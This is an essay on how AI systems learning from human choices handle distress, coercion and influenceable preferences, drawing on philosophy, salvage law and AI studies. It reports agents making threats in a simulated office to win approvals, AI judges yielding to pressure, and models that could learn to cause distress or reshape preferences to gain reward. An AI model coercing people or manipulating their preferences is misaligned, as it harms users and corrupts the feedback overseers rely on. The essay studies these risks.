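Developers could rely less on users' ratings and have paid raters or AI judges assess the conversations. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well both keep track of their own judgements. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times each, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person had picked an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer,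 which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The result suggests that a rater's explanation is a poor check on whether a system recorded the right preference. It doesn't prove that people's original choices were arbitrary, because the experiment only changed what they saw afterwards, and some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text that they had little reason to care about, whereas a woman with a kidney stone would presumably notice if someone told her she had asked for more pain.

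Wu gave 15 AI judges a similar test by falsely telling them they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some judges seemed to catch the mistake by rereading their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them state a choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Pressure was much more effective than misstating the choice. When Wu correctly stated the judges' choices but pushed them to switch, the typical judge did so 91% of the time.

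A developer might not notice if the resulting labels were wrong. Wu reversed some of the preferences in the data used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual accuracy score by less than one percentage point. With half reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the chosen answers' scores kept rising as the number of options grew. These errors were random. If raters instead consistently preferred conversations that ended in comfort, as the peak-end experiments suggest they might, the reward model could learn that preference without showing any fault.

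### Has any system hurt people in order to help them?

Current models can use coercion if someone gives them the means and tells them to. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent had to get another to approve a flawed proposal, and it had tools to penalize that agent or put a named person at risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, while the Claude models almost never did. Telling the agent to coerce raised approvals by about 6 percentage points on average, and the approving agents never gave the threats as their reason. The agents were following instructions in a simulated office, so the study doesn't show whether a system would learn to threaten people to get better feedback.

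The companion apps come closer, because the same product can both cause and relieve a user's distress. But the outages that make users panic are accidents, and nobody has shown that a model learned to make itself unavailable. The farewell messages appear to create a want deliberately, but the want is mild and the app's training may have played no part in it.

To show that a system causes suffering in order to relieve it, researchers would need to find one that upset people without being told to, and did so more as training went on. They would also need to train a second copy that got no extra reward for relieving distress, and show that it didn't learn to do the same. Williams and colleagues' method could be adapted for this, with simulated users who are grateful for comfort and don't notice that the system upset them. In 2024, the team tried training over conversations of up to ten turns,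 but the process was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

Studies of deployed systems could easily miss a chatbot that causes distress and then gets approval for relieving it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, as their privacy rules required. If a chatbot frightened someone on Monday and comforted them on Tuesday, the data would show two unrelated conversations, and the second might well have a thumbs-up.

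## Should choices made in distress be ignored?

The obvious fix for the relief example is to discard every choice the woman makes while in pain. Without her pleas for the drug, the system couldn't infer a gap of 9 between relief and continued pain. If it scored every step in pain as 0, whether or not she was treated, causing her pain and then relieving it would score 0, while helping her twice would score 2.

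Ignoring choices made in distress would stop the system from giving her a kidney stone, but it would also give the system no reason to treat one she got anyway. The system would value morphine at 0 and a lift to the shops at 1, so it would drive the man to the shops and leave her in agony. It would also learn nothing if she asked it to stop a treatment that hurt.

Philosophers ran into a similar problem when they asked which of a person's desires matter to how well that person's life goes.

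### Parfit's addict

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) examines the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. The "summative" version assigns each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to the desire's strength, then adds them to measure how well the life goes.

Parfit then makes an offer to a reader who accepts this theory. He will inject the reader with an addictive drug, and from then on the reader will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. That will never happen, because Parfit will provide ample supplies of the drug. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and the reader will spend the rest of each day as they do now.

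You would probably refuse Parfit's offer, and if he addicted you anyway, you would regret it. But your regret might be mild, since the only drawbacks are the thought of being addicted and the bother of carrying supplies. Suppose your wish to be cured has a strength of 2 and your morning desire a strength of 10. Each day of addiction then adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the sum, and a year adds 2,920. The summative theory implies that Parfit has done you a great favour, a conclusion he finds implausible.

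In the relief example, the learner went wrong because it lacked the situation constant. In Parfit's example, we know the strength of every desire and the addict never suffers, but the sum of fulfilled desires still favours the injection. Better measurement therefore can't fully fix a system that relies on that sum.

A system that learns human values should not discard choices made in pain, because it would then ignore the person's desire for the pain to stop. Parfit raises the same problem for the proposal to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This rule would exclude an addict's craving for a drug, but it would also exclude the intense desire of someone in great pain not to be in that state, since that person would prefer not to have this desire either. It would follow that being in great pain can't be bad for anyone, which is absurd.

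Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. In his example of a drug addiction, your desire for each morning's injection is local. Both before and after the first injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view the addiction makes your life worse. Your morning desires don't count separately, because you already considered them when you formed the global preference.

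This also gives the right answer for the woman with the kidney stone. She ranks a day of ordinary help first, a day of pain followed by relief second, and a day of untreated pain last. A system that followed this ranking would relieve her pain but wouldn't cause it.

Parfit offers another reason to reject adding up value. He compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 and a drab one 1, the drab life has the greater total from its 5,001st year, but Parfit would still prefer the fifty superb years.

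### How defenders of desire theories reply

In the 2016 survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood objects that many people and animals have no global preferences. A baby with an earache has no view about its life as a whole, so a strict global theory can't explain why the earache is bad for it. We could ask what the baby would want if it could form such preferences, but we would have to guess the answer.

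Heathwood also cites doubts about whether global preferences should always override conflicting local ones. One possible reason for doubt is that the pregnant women who turned down an anaesthetic in advance, then changed their minds, may have made their original choice with a poor idea of what the pain would be like.

Heathwood's later paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), offers a different solution. It distinguishes between things people want only in the sense that they are disposed to go after them and things people want because they find them genuinely appealing. Heathwood argues that people benefit only from fulfilling the second kind of desire. To illustrate the first kind, Heathwood compares Parfit's addict to the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing them.

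If the drug appeals to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the injection is a benefit, even if the addict wishes not to be addicted. Parfit's drug causes no illness, needs no rising doses and never runs out, so giving it to someone is more like introducing them to a food they come to love. This position is consistent, but it would allow a system to override someone's refusal for their own good, as long as it could make them enjoy the result.

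The woman's desire for relief is certainly genuine, so Heathwood's restriction rightly leaves it in. A summative theory also counts the time when that desire was unfulfilled. If each step of unfulfilled desire counts as −9 and each step of relief as +9, a morning of pain followed by an afternoon of relief totals 0, so the system should instead give her two steps of ordinary help, which total 2. But if the stone lasts another step and the drug keeps working, the painful plan totals −9 + 9 + 9 = 9, compared with 3 for three steps of ordinary help. The painful plan then scores higher, although its true value is −10 − 1 − 1 = −12.

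This sum omits that when the woman is healthy, her wish not to be in agony is also fulfilled, though she never thinks about it. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* that people do have such dormant desires. Most people want to keep their jobs, for example, but feel nothing about it until they might lose them. If her dormant wish also counts for 9 per step, three steps of help score 30 and the painful plan still scores 9.

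This repair would be hard to reconcile with Heathwood's theory. In one of the paper's examples, a woman in a museum hears someone remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees. She has a fulfilled desire not to be eaten, but she is no better off, because the danger is too remote for her to care about. To most healthy people, the danger of a kidney stone is nearly as remote. However philosophers settle the matter, a learner can't observe a dormant desire in anyone's choices, so it still lacks the situation constant.

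Mariqueo-Russell's main proposal is to give more weight to desires that last. Shouting at another driver in a fit of road rage would then benefit you less than finishing the book you have wanted to write for years. This helps with strong, brief impulses, but the woman with the kidney stone may also want morphine for only a few days. The proposal protects her only if we treat her plea for morphine as part of a lifelong desire not to be in agony.

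### Threats, offers and baselines

Perhaps a system should discard only the choices that someone else forced on a person, which would require a test for coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces much of the debate about such tests to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a baseline, the course of events against which "worse" and "better" are measured. Nozick distinguishes two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with the decent treatment that morality requires. Nozick uses whichever baseline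 the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so the slave owner is making a threat.

A care system that worked out what was normal from its own records could easily mistake a threat for an offer. If it had withheld the woman's painkillers for a month, then proposed to supply them in return for her savings, the proposal would look generous compared with those records. Using the normal course of events as the baseline can also make an offer look like a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer.

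Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory of coercion depends on two moral judgments. A proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate, typically because it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be, and only if the victim is morally entitled to give in. Someone may be entitled to damage a car to save their arm, for example, but not to kill to save their flowers. According to *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer also allows several baselines for judging whether someone would be worse off, depending on what is at issue.

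This theory is hard to use for value learning, because the system would need to know what people owe each other before it could tell which choices to learn from. David Zimmerman tried to explain coercive offers without such moral judgements. He argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other person from getting something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job and stops the worker from finding another. Joel Feinberg doesn't require this interference. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother has sex with him. The millionaire did nothing to cause her situation, but Feinberg considers the offer coercive because she has no acceptable alternative.

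The tests give different answers for the cases in this section:

| Proposal | Would refusal leave them worse off than usual? | Worse off than they have a right to be? | Did the proposer block something better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber: your money or your life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slave owner: obey and avoid tomorrow's beating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant: pay the new, higher price | Yes | Usually not | No |
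| Care system: pay for the drug it has been withholding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Millionaire: sex in return for the child's treatment | No | Disputed | No |

Zimmerman's test, in the last column, best fits distress that someone deliberately engineered. Applying the test requires knowing who caused the situation, which a record of choices may not show.

Even a clearly coerced choice can be informative, as in the robbery. Kiener notes that some theorists doubt whether one concept of coercion can serve every purpose, since a threat serious enough to wrong someone may not be serious enough to excuse what they do in response. Philosophers mostly developed these tests to decide whether consent is valid or who deserves blame. Even when a choice fails both tests, a system can learn from it which of the bad options the person preferred.

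### What a rescuer may charge

A ship is sinking, and the captain of the only tug nearby demands an enormous sum to save it. The tug didn't cause the danger, and without it the owner would lose the ship, so by most of these tests the captain is making an offer. The owner would be foolish to refuse, but it seems wrong to hold the owner to the price.

Courts can set aside bargains made in distress. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna*, an English case from 1903, a tug's master had demanded "£1,000 or no rope" from a ship in danger. The court set the agreement aside and awarded £200. Under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a court can annul or change a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair. When courts set a reward, they consider the value of the property saved, the danger and the salvors' skill, among other things, and try to make it high enough to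 encourage future rescues.

The law therefore accepts the owner's choice as good evidence that the rescue was worth having, but doesn't accept the agreed price as evidence of what the rescuer should get. If a system measured the value of its help by how much desperate people would give up for it, it would be setting that value the way the tug master set his price.

Two other rules in the convention also fit the relief example well. A court can reduce or refuse payment if the salvor's own fault made the rescue necessary, so a tug captain who rams a ship can't expect a full reward for towing it to safety. And people whose lives are saved don't have to pay their rescuers. A ship's master must help anyone in danger at sea if this doesn't seriously endanger the ship or those on board. For lives, then, the law uses something like a moral baseline, in which rescue is already owed.

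But a court hears evidence about who caused the danger and what a fair price would be, while a learner that sees only the owner's acceptance has no evidence about either.

### Dropping only suspect choices

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more selective way to discard choices. They observe that people sometimes choose differently from the same options because of conditions that shouldn't matter to their welfare, such as how the options are presented. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

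This rule often gives no answer, because a single contrary choice blocks a conclusion. If a man chooses a safe investment on 99 calm days and a gamble on one frantic day, neither option counts as better. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest removing "suspect" choices, meaning those where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or processed information badly. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way. They don't want to be hit, so an economist shouldn't infer a preference from the step.

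The proposal would sensibly remove some choices made in distress, such as taking the wrong drug after misreading a label. But the woman with the kidney stone who asks for a painkiller understands her options, and so does the man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint. Their choices should stay in the data, so the proposal doesn't solve the relief example.

This approach also leaves open who decides which choices are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel hoped that psychology and neuroscience could provide independent evidence, but experts can disagree about what it shows. Kahneman and colleagues considered students' choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake, whereas Ariely and Loewenstein thought a preference for a gentler ending could be reasonable. Whoever decides has a lot of power, because in the investment example, whether any conclusion can be drawn depends on whether they count the gamble's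 one day.

Letting the learning system decide which choices to ignore would be especially risky. A patient who is frightened of the system will probably show signs of poor judgement while asking it to stop. If the system can dismiss that request as unreliable, it can discard evidence that it is doing harm.

### When people get used to having little

Discarding choices can't help with people who have stopped asking for things. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what you can have. The fox didn't intend to change its preference, so the fact that it no longer wants grapes doesn't make it fair to give it none.

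Amartya Sen found an example in a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in 40 did, even though widows were a badly deprived group. Assigning doctors based on complaints would therefore have favored the widowers.

Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. In her view, a person's failure to ask for these things doesn't show that they don't matter. The objection is that using such a list lets an outsider overrule people who already have little say in their own lives.

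The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that many of these people don't prefer deprivation. They are choosing the best option they have and would choose something better if they could get it. On this view, a woman who stays with a violent husband because she has no money may prefer staying to homelessness, but that doesn't mean she prefers staying to a safe home of her own. An observer doesn't need to discard her choice, but does need to consider what her options were, as in the robbery.

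Baber's explanation probably doesn't cover everyone. Some people come to think they deserve little, and would turn down a better option at first. But the explanation is still a reason to offer people more options before deciding that their preferences are defective.

Taking options away can be worse than accepting a choice made under pressure. A man who borrows at a ruinous rate to pay for surgery is no better off if a regulator forbids the loan and he goes without the operation. Kiener mentions prisoners who can be released early if they agree to chemical castration. If the pressure makes their consent invalid, they remain in prison, which they may consider worse.

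In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends people's choices more broadly. Suppose a late-night advertisement makes someone want a hair-cutting gadget. If they no longer want it when it arrives, getting it did them no good. But if they are pleased with it and can afford it, Heathwood says it benefited them, whatever one thinks of the advertisement.

A person can also make a considered choice while in terrible pain. Parfit describes how Sigmund Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. A system that ignored every choice made in pain would have ignored his refusal and might have drugged him.

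### Preferences turned around by threats

Sometimes the threat is long past by the time a person chooses. *Preference Inversion* (Benquo, 2025), a forum post, argues that people can be threatened into sincerely rejecting things they would otherwise want. Its main example is a religious upbringing that teaches children that sex is dirty. Some of them still find sex difficult after they marry, when their community approves of it. Removing choices made under threat wouldn't remove the choices these people make, because no one is threatening them any more.

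Benquo says in the comments that this matters for charities, which may treat people's stated wishes as their real ones even when those wishes reflect unequal power. For instance, an aid programme might teach people to endorse schooling and office work, then count their endorsement as a success.

The post's evidence is thin. It describes a chimpanzee who hid his erection with his hand when a dominant male appeared, but the chimpanzee evidently still wanted to mate. This is evidence that animals conceal desires under threat, not that they lose or reverse them.

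In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that social pressure can also correct foolish preferences. A child who would happily live on sweets may later be glad that adults interfered. The commenter added that everyone grows up under some pressure, so we can't observe what people would want without it. Benquo accepted that some pressure passes on useful knowledge, and suggested distinguishing helpful from harmful pressure by its effects. Harmful pressure would tend to leave people in lasting conflict with themselves, while helpful pressure would make it easier for them to achieve their other goals.

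Those are reasonable questions, but answering them requires following someone's life for years and judging how it is going, so the observer is no longer relying on choices alone.

### Satisfying a desire and creating one

A simpler position is that the choices people make in distress are good evidence of how to help them, but no evidence that it was acceptable to cause the distress. The woman's pleas show that she should get the drug, but not that anyone should have given her a kidney stone.

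In 1989, the political philosopher Brian Barry defended the idea that it is good to satisfy the desires people have, but that there is no similar reason to create desires in order to satisfy them. St. Jules calls theories of this kind "preference-affecting" in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. They resemble the view in population ethics that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people.

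The position works well in Parfit's addiction case. The first injection creates the desire each morning for another, so that desire doesn't count in favour of the first injection, while the person's existing wish not to be addicted counts against it. But once the person is addicted, there is good reason to keep supplying the drug.

The rule becomes harder to defend as a theory of how well someone's life goes. A doctor who finds the woman in pain from the kidney stone should count relief as a large benefit, but the system that causes the stone can't count it as a benefit when deciding whether to cause the pain. How good her day was then seems to depend on whether the doctor or the system is evaluating it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey avoids this problem by applying the rule to reasons for acting instead of to well-being. But then it can be right to choose something that leaves a person worse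 off, which also needs explaining.

Christoph Fehige gives a more radical answer, that an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person but a fulfilled one is neither good nor bad. Creating a desire and then satisfying it therefore leaves the person no better off. In the three-step example, a morning of pain subtracts 9 and relief adds nothing, so the painful plan scores −9 and ordinary help scores 0. This matches the rule from economics that sets the best option in every situation to zero. But Fehige's view implies that a life with every desire fulfilled is no better than never having existed, which few people accept.

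Creating a desire can also be kind. People introduce their friends to climbing, opera and spicy food, and the friends are often grateful. The rule overlooks this benefit because it gives a system no reason to create desires, so it works better for distress than for desires in general.

### Hardship that people choose

Distress can be acceptable when people choose it for the sake of something else. A runner who feels awful twenty miles into a marathon may still be glad she entered. She could step off the course, so every mile she continues shows that she prefers finishing the race to escaping the discomfort. The woman with the kidney stone can't opt out of her illness. Choices made in distress can therefore show that the distress was acceptable if leaving is a real option and the person knows it, so the position above is too strong in saying that they never can.

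Staying isn't conclusive, though, because the runner may be afraid of disappointing her coach, and a user who keeps talking to a companion app may only want to see what it was going to say.

In other cases, choices made in distress are a poor guide even to how to help. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits and craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month. If he begs a friend for one in the second week, the friend should probably refuse, especially if he asked the friend beforehand to do so. According to Heathwood, the month is bad for him while it lasts, even though at every moment he does what he most wants to do, which is not to smoke. An observer who counted each decision not to smoke as a satisfied preference would conclude that the month was very good for him.

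A therapist treating a fear of spiders may ask the patient to stay near one until the fear eases. The patient might want to leave within seconds. Leaving would bring immediate relief but could make the fear harder to treat. The therapist therefore agrees on the exercise with the patient in advance and encourages them to stay. The patient can still end the session. Otherwise, a therapist could use the earlier agreement to justify almost anything.

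Advance agreements are less reliable when people haven't experienced what they are agreeing to. A woman who writes in her birth plan that she doesn't want an epidural may ask for one during labour. Doctors and midwives will generally follow the later request if she understands what she is asking for and an epidural is safe, since she now knows how much labour hurts.

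## Whose preferences should count when the system can change them?

When a woman in labour asks for the epidural she refused in her birth plan, her doctors didn't cause the pain that changed her mind, so they only have to decide which of her two wishes to follow. A care system that can cause pain can also influence what a patient wants, so a rule such as "follow the latest request" gives it an incentive to produce requests that are easy to satisfy.

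*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) presents a formal model of this problem and uses it to compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve.

### One person, several reward functions

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions lead from one state to another, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward model adds a "cognitive state", θ. This includes anything in a person's head that affects how they rate what the system does, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change the cognitive state as well as the world.

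Each reward function rates every step, including steps the person would live through in a different cognitive state. In the paper's main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate these at 100 and −100. No plan is best by both sets of ratings, so someone has to decide which ratings count before there can be a best plan. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

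The woman with the kidney stone also has two selves. Suppose the system can give her a stone in the first step and keep her supplied with the drug for as long as it likes. Her selves rate the steps like this:

| What happens in the step | Her healthy self | Her ill self |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help while well | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing done while well | 0 | 0 |
| The system gives her a stone | −10 | 0 |
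| Pain with the drug | −1 | 9 |

The healthy self's ratings are the true values from the relief example. The ill self's are what a naive learner would take from her pleas, with untreated pain as the zero and nothing but the drug mattering to her. (If someone asked her, she would surely say that she'd rather be well.)

Now suppose the system scores each step by the self she has at the time. Her healthy self rates the first step of the painful plan at −10, and her ill self rates each later step at 9. Over H steps, the plan scores −10 + 9(H − 1), while ordinary help scores H:

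| Number of steps | Ordinary help | Pain, then relief | True value of pain, then relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −11 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | −12 |
| 10 | 10 | 71 | −19 |

The system now counts her healthy self's objection to getting the stone, so it does better than the naive learner, which chose the painful plan even over two steps. But the system counts the objection only once, and by the third step her ill self's appreciation outweighs it.

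Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two reward functions, fully predictable actions and a change in the person that can't be undone. Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences the person has at that time, and can earn a higher average score per step after changing the person than it can without changing them. If it plans far enough ahead, every best plan includes the change.

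In the relief example, the averages approach 9 per step with the stone and 1 without it. Any one-off cost therefore only delays the harm. If the healthy self rated getting the stone at −1,000 instead of −10, the painful plan would still win from 127 steps onwards, which is less than six days if a step lasts an hour. (The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who can change back, but the sums work out the same way. Turning him into a conspiracy theorist also pays from the third step.)

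The system may even change someone who would rather be left alone both before and after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence raises these ratings to 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, but influencing them twice and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

The extra 20 works like the situation constant. Subtracting it from the second self's ratings wouldn't change that self's preferences, but it would remove the incentive, since the same plan would then score only 5. Adding different selves' ratings makes sense only if the ratings share a scale, and the paper notes that philosophers and economists dispute whether they can. If the ill self rated a step of pain with the drug at its true value of −1, the painful plan would never score highest.

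### How far ahead the system plans

One precaution is to limit how far ahead the system plans. In the relief example, a system that looked only two steps ahead would never cause the stone. A short horizon can also prevent some kinds of influence, because a system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten.

But a short horizon can hide harm too. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes people trust the site less later, so it scores well only if the system leaves out later effects. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A care system with the same fault might serve the woman a salty dinner she enjoys tonight without counting the kidney stone it helps cause next month.

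No single planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues constructed one case in which a system benefits from influencing people's preferences only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, and another in which it benefits at every odd number of steps and no even number.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, then retrains its predictions on the results. It never plans beyond the next recommendation, but if its predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole session.

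### Eight ways to choose

The paper's eight objectives differ mainly in whose ratings they use. Here is what each does with three steps of the relief example, if the woman starts out healthy and would stay healthy without the system:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Ordinary help | Pain, then relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step as rated by her self at the time | 3 | **8** |
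| Final | All steps as rated by the self she ends up with | 3 | **18** |
| Initial | All steps as rated by the self she starts with | 3 | −12 |
| Natural-shift | Each step as rated by the self she would have had without the system | 3 | −12 |
| Constrained | Real-time score, but only for plans that leave her selves as they would have been without the system | 3 | Not allowed |
| Myopic | The next step only, as rated by her current self | 1 | −10 |
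| Privileged (healthy self chosen) | All steps as rated by one self that the designer picks | 3 | −12 |
| Unambiguously desirable | No total; every self must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction | Allowed | Not allowed |

Only the real-time and final objectives choose the pain. Unfortunately, both resemble methods in use. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning counts clicks from users as they are at the moment of clicking, which is close to the real-time objective. RLHF for chatbots is close to the final objective if we treat each word as a step, because annotators judge an answer after it has had its full effect on them. (If we treat each whole reply as a step, RLHF looks myopic instead. All these comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions.)

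The final objective is the worse of the two here. Over two steps, it already scores the painful plan higher, by 9 to 2, because it doesn't count the preferences of the healthy self who objected to the stone. Relying on final preferences is reasonable when an experience has taught people something, since they often understand it better afterwards. But a captive who ends up grateful to a kidnapper for food and blankets would also give the kidnapping a good rating. A real patient would probably still resent the stone, and the final objective would then reject the plan, but it would also reward any system that found a way to stop her resenting it.

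The initial objective protects the woman only because she starts out healthy. Suppose she is already ill when the system first learns her preferences, and the system could cure her. It would score 9 for each step of pain with the drug and 0 for each step of helping her once she was well, so it would not remove the stone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Even if Bob stopped believing in conspiracy theories on his own, a system trained on the ratings he gave as a believer would try to make him believe them again.

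Serving the initial self can also make the later self miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. By his original ratings, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although his later self would rate every step at −10.

The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for the ways people would change without the system. But suppose the woman was going to get a stone anyway, so that her natural self is ill from the second step. Over three steps, preventing the stone and helping her scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, while letting it come and relieving it scores −10 + 9 + 9 = 8. The system therefore has a good reason not to prevent the stone, although it has no reason to cause one.

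Under the constrained objective, the system also can't prevent that stone, since doing so would change how she rates things. The constraint would rule out most teaching and therapy too, which people seek out because they want to change.

A myopic system would give her the drug when she was in pain, but it wouldn't cause the pain. It would also never remind her to drink water if the reminders slightly annoyed her, because the benefit comes later.

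The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right self, but deciding which self is right is the original problem. Even the right choice may not prevent the assistant from influencing the user. For example, if the designer picks Derek's ambitious self, the assistant still turns him into someone who hates poetry.

That leaves the "unambiguously desirable" objective, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves. A plan qualifies only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The system then drops a qualifying plan if at least one self rates another qualifying plan higher and no self rates that other plan lower. This permits beneficial influence, such as helping someone choose between two careers when every possible self thinks either would be better than staying stuck.

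The drawback is that every possible self has a veto. If the system could turn the woman into a recluse who hated being driven anywhere, the recluse would object to lifts to the shops, so the system would have to stop offering them. This is true even though the recluse would exist only if the system created her. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only plan that qualifies.

The test can also be too lenient, because it compares whole plans with inaction and lets help at one time offset harm at another. Suppose a 13-step plan has eleven steps of ordinary help, one in which the system gives the woman a stone, and one of relief. Her healthy self rates the plan at 11 − 10 − 1 = 0, the same as inaction, and her ill self rates it at 9, which is better than inaction, so the plan qualifies. Thirteen steps of ordinary help don't displace it, because her ill self rates them at 0.

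Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives are flawed because each risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use. They also give a reason to doubt that a better formula would work. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's ratings are identical. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat them the same way.

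I think the example counts against formulas that use only ratings, not against every possible rule, since we know things about Bob and Diana that the ratings leave out. The model also has no direct way to record how people feel about being changed, as the paper acknowledges. Diana, for example, may have hired the trainer because she wanted to be pushed. The paper is cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

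Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that alignment should aim to govern how AI systems change people's preferences, rather than to satisfy the preferences people have at a given moment. They review evidence that hunger and scarcity change what people choose, that making a choice can change how much people like the options afterwards, and that the wording of a question can shape the answer. So a system can't avoid influencing people just by asking them what they want.

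One proposal is that preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. Protection from manipulation would rule out secretly giving someone a kidney stone to change their preferences. The endorsement requirement is harder to apply, because a person converted to a conspiracy theory may endorse the conversion after much reflection.

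### What people would want under better conditions

Perhaps the preferences that count should be those of an idealized version of a person, rather than those of any of their actual selves. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which would have an AI do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. He proposed it for humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person. It resembles an older ethical theory that appeals to the judgement of an ideal observer, whom the philosopher Richard Brandt described as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm.

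In theory, this solves the relief example. Someone calm isn't choosing under duress, and someone with a vivid enough imagination won't underestimate pain they aren't feeling, as calm people usually do. An idealised version of the woman would know exactly how bad the stone was and choose two steps of ordinary help. She would also want the drug if she got a stone anyway.

But nobody can ask her. Carroll and colleagues treat idealised preferences as a kind of privileged objective and see two ways to find them. A system could correct the real woman's answers for her mistakes, but that requires an accurate account of those mistakes, which behaviour alone can't supply. Or someone could put her in conditions where she makes no mistakes, but no such conditions exist. The researchers also doubt that every person has a single set of true preferences.

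Stuart Armstrong, who devised the heroin model, has a more practical programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI makes most of the inferences and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining what it finds.

The AI starts with the judgements people make when they imagine a situation, for instance that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake or that someone is dangerous. It weights these judgements by how strongly the person holds them and combines them into one utility function. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing they cared less about money, and these can change the weights.

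Armstrong counts only judgements that people make, or would make, in "reasonable" situations, because drugs or brain surgery could get someone to endorse almost anything. The AI must have no influence over which situations count as reasonable. These conditions would exclude a craving that the AI had forced on someone. It is less clear how to treat pleas from a woman in agony, who is under extreme pressure but right that she needs the drug.

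How preferences are combined matters too. Adding them up would let a very strong desire for relief outweigh many weaker preferences. For preferences that are central to who someone is, Armstrong suggests a "smooth minimum", which gives most weight to whichever preference is least satisfied. This requires a zero point for each preference, which Armstrong would base on the person's own idea of the status quo. The woman's is presumably good health, which is the right zero point, but after a year of pain and relief she might think of pain as normal.

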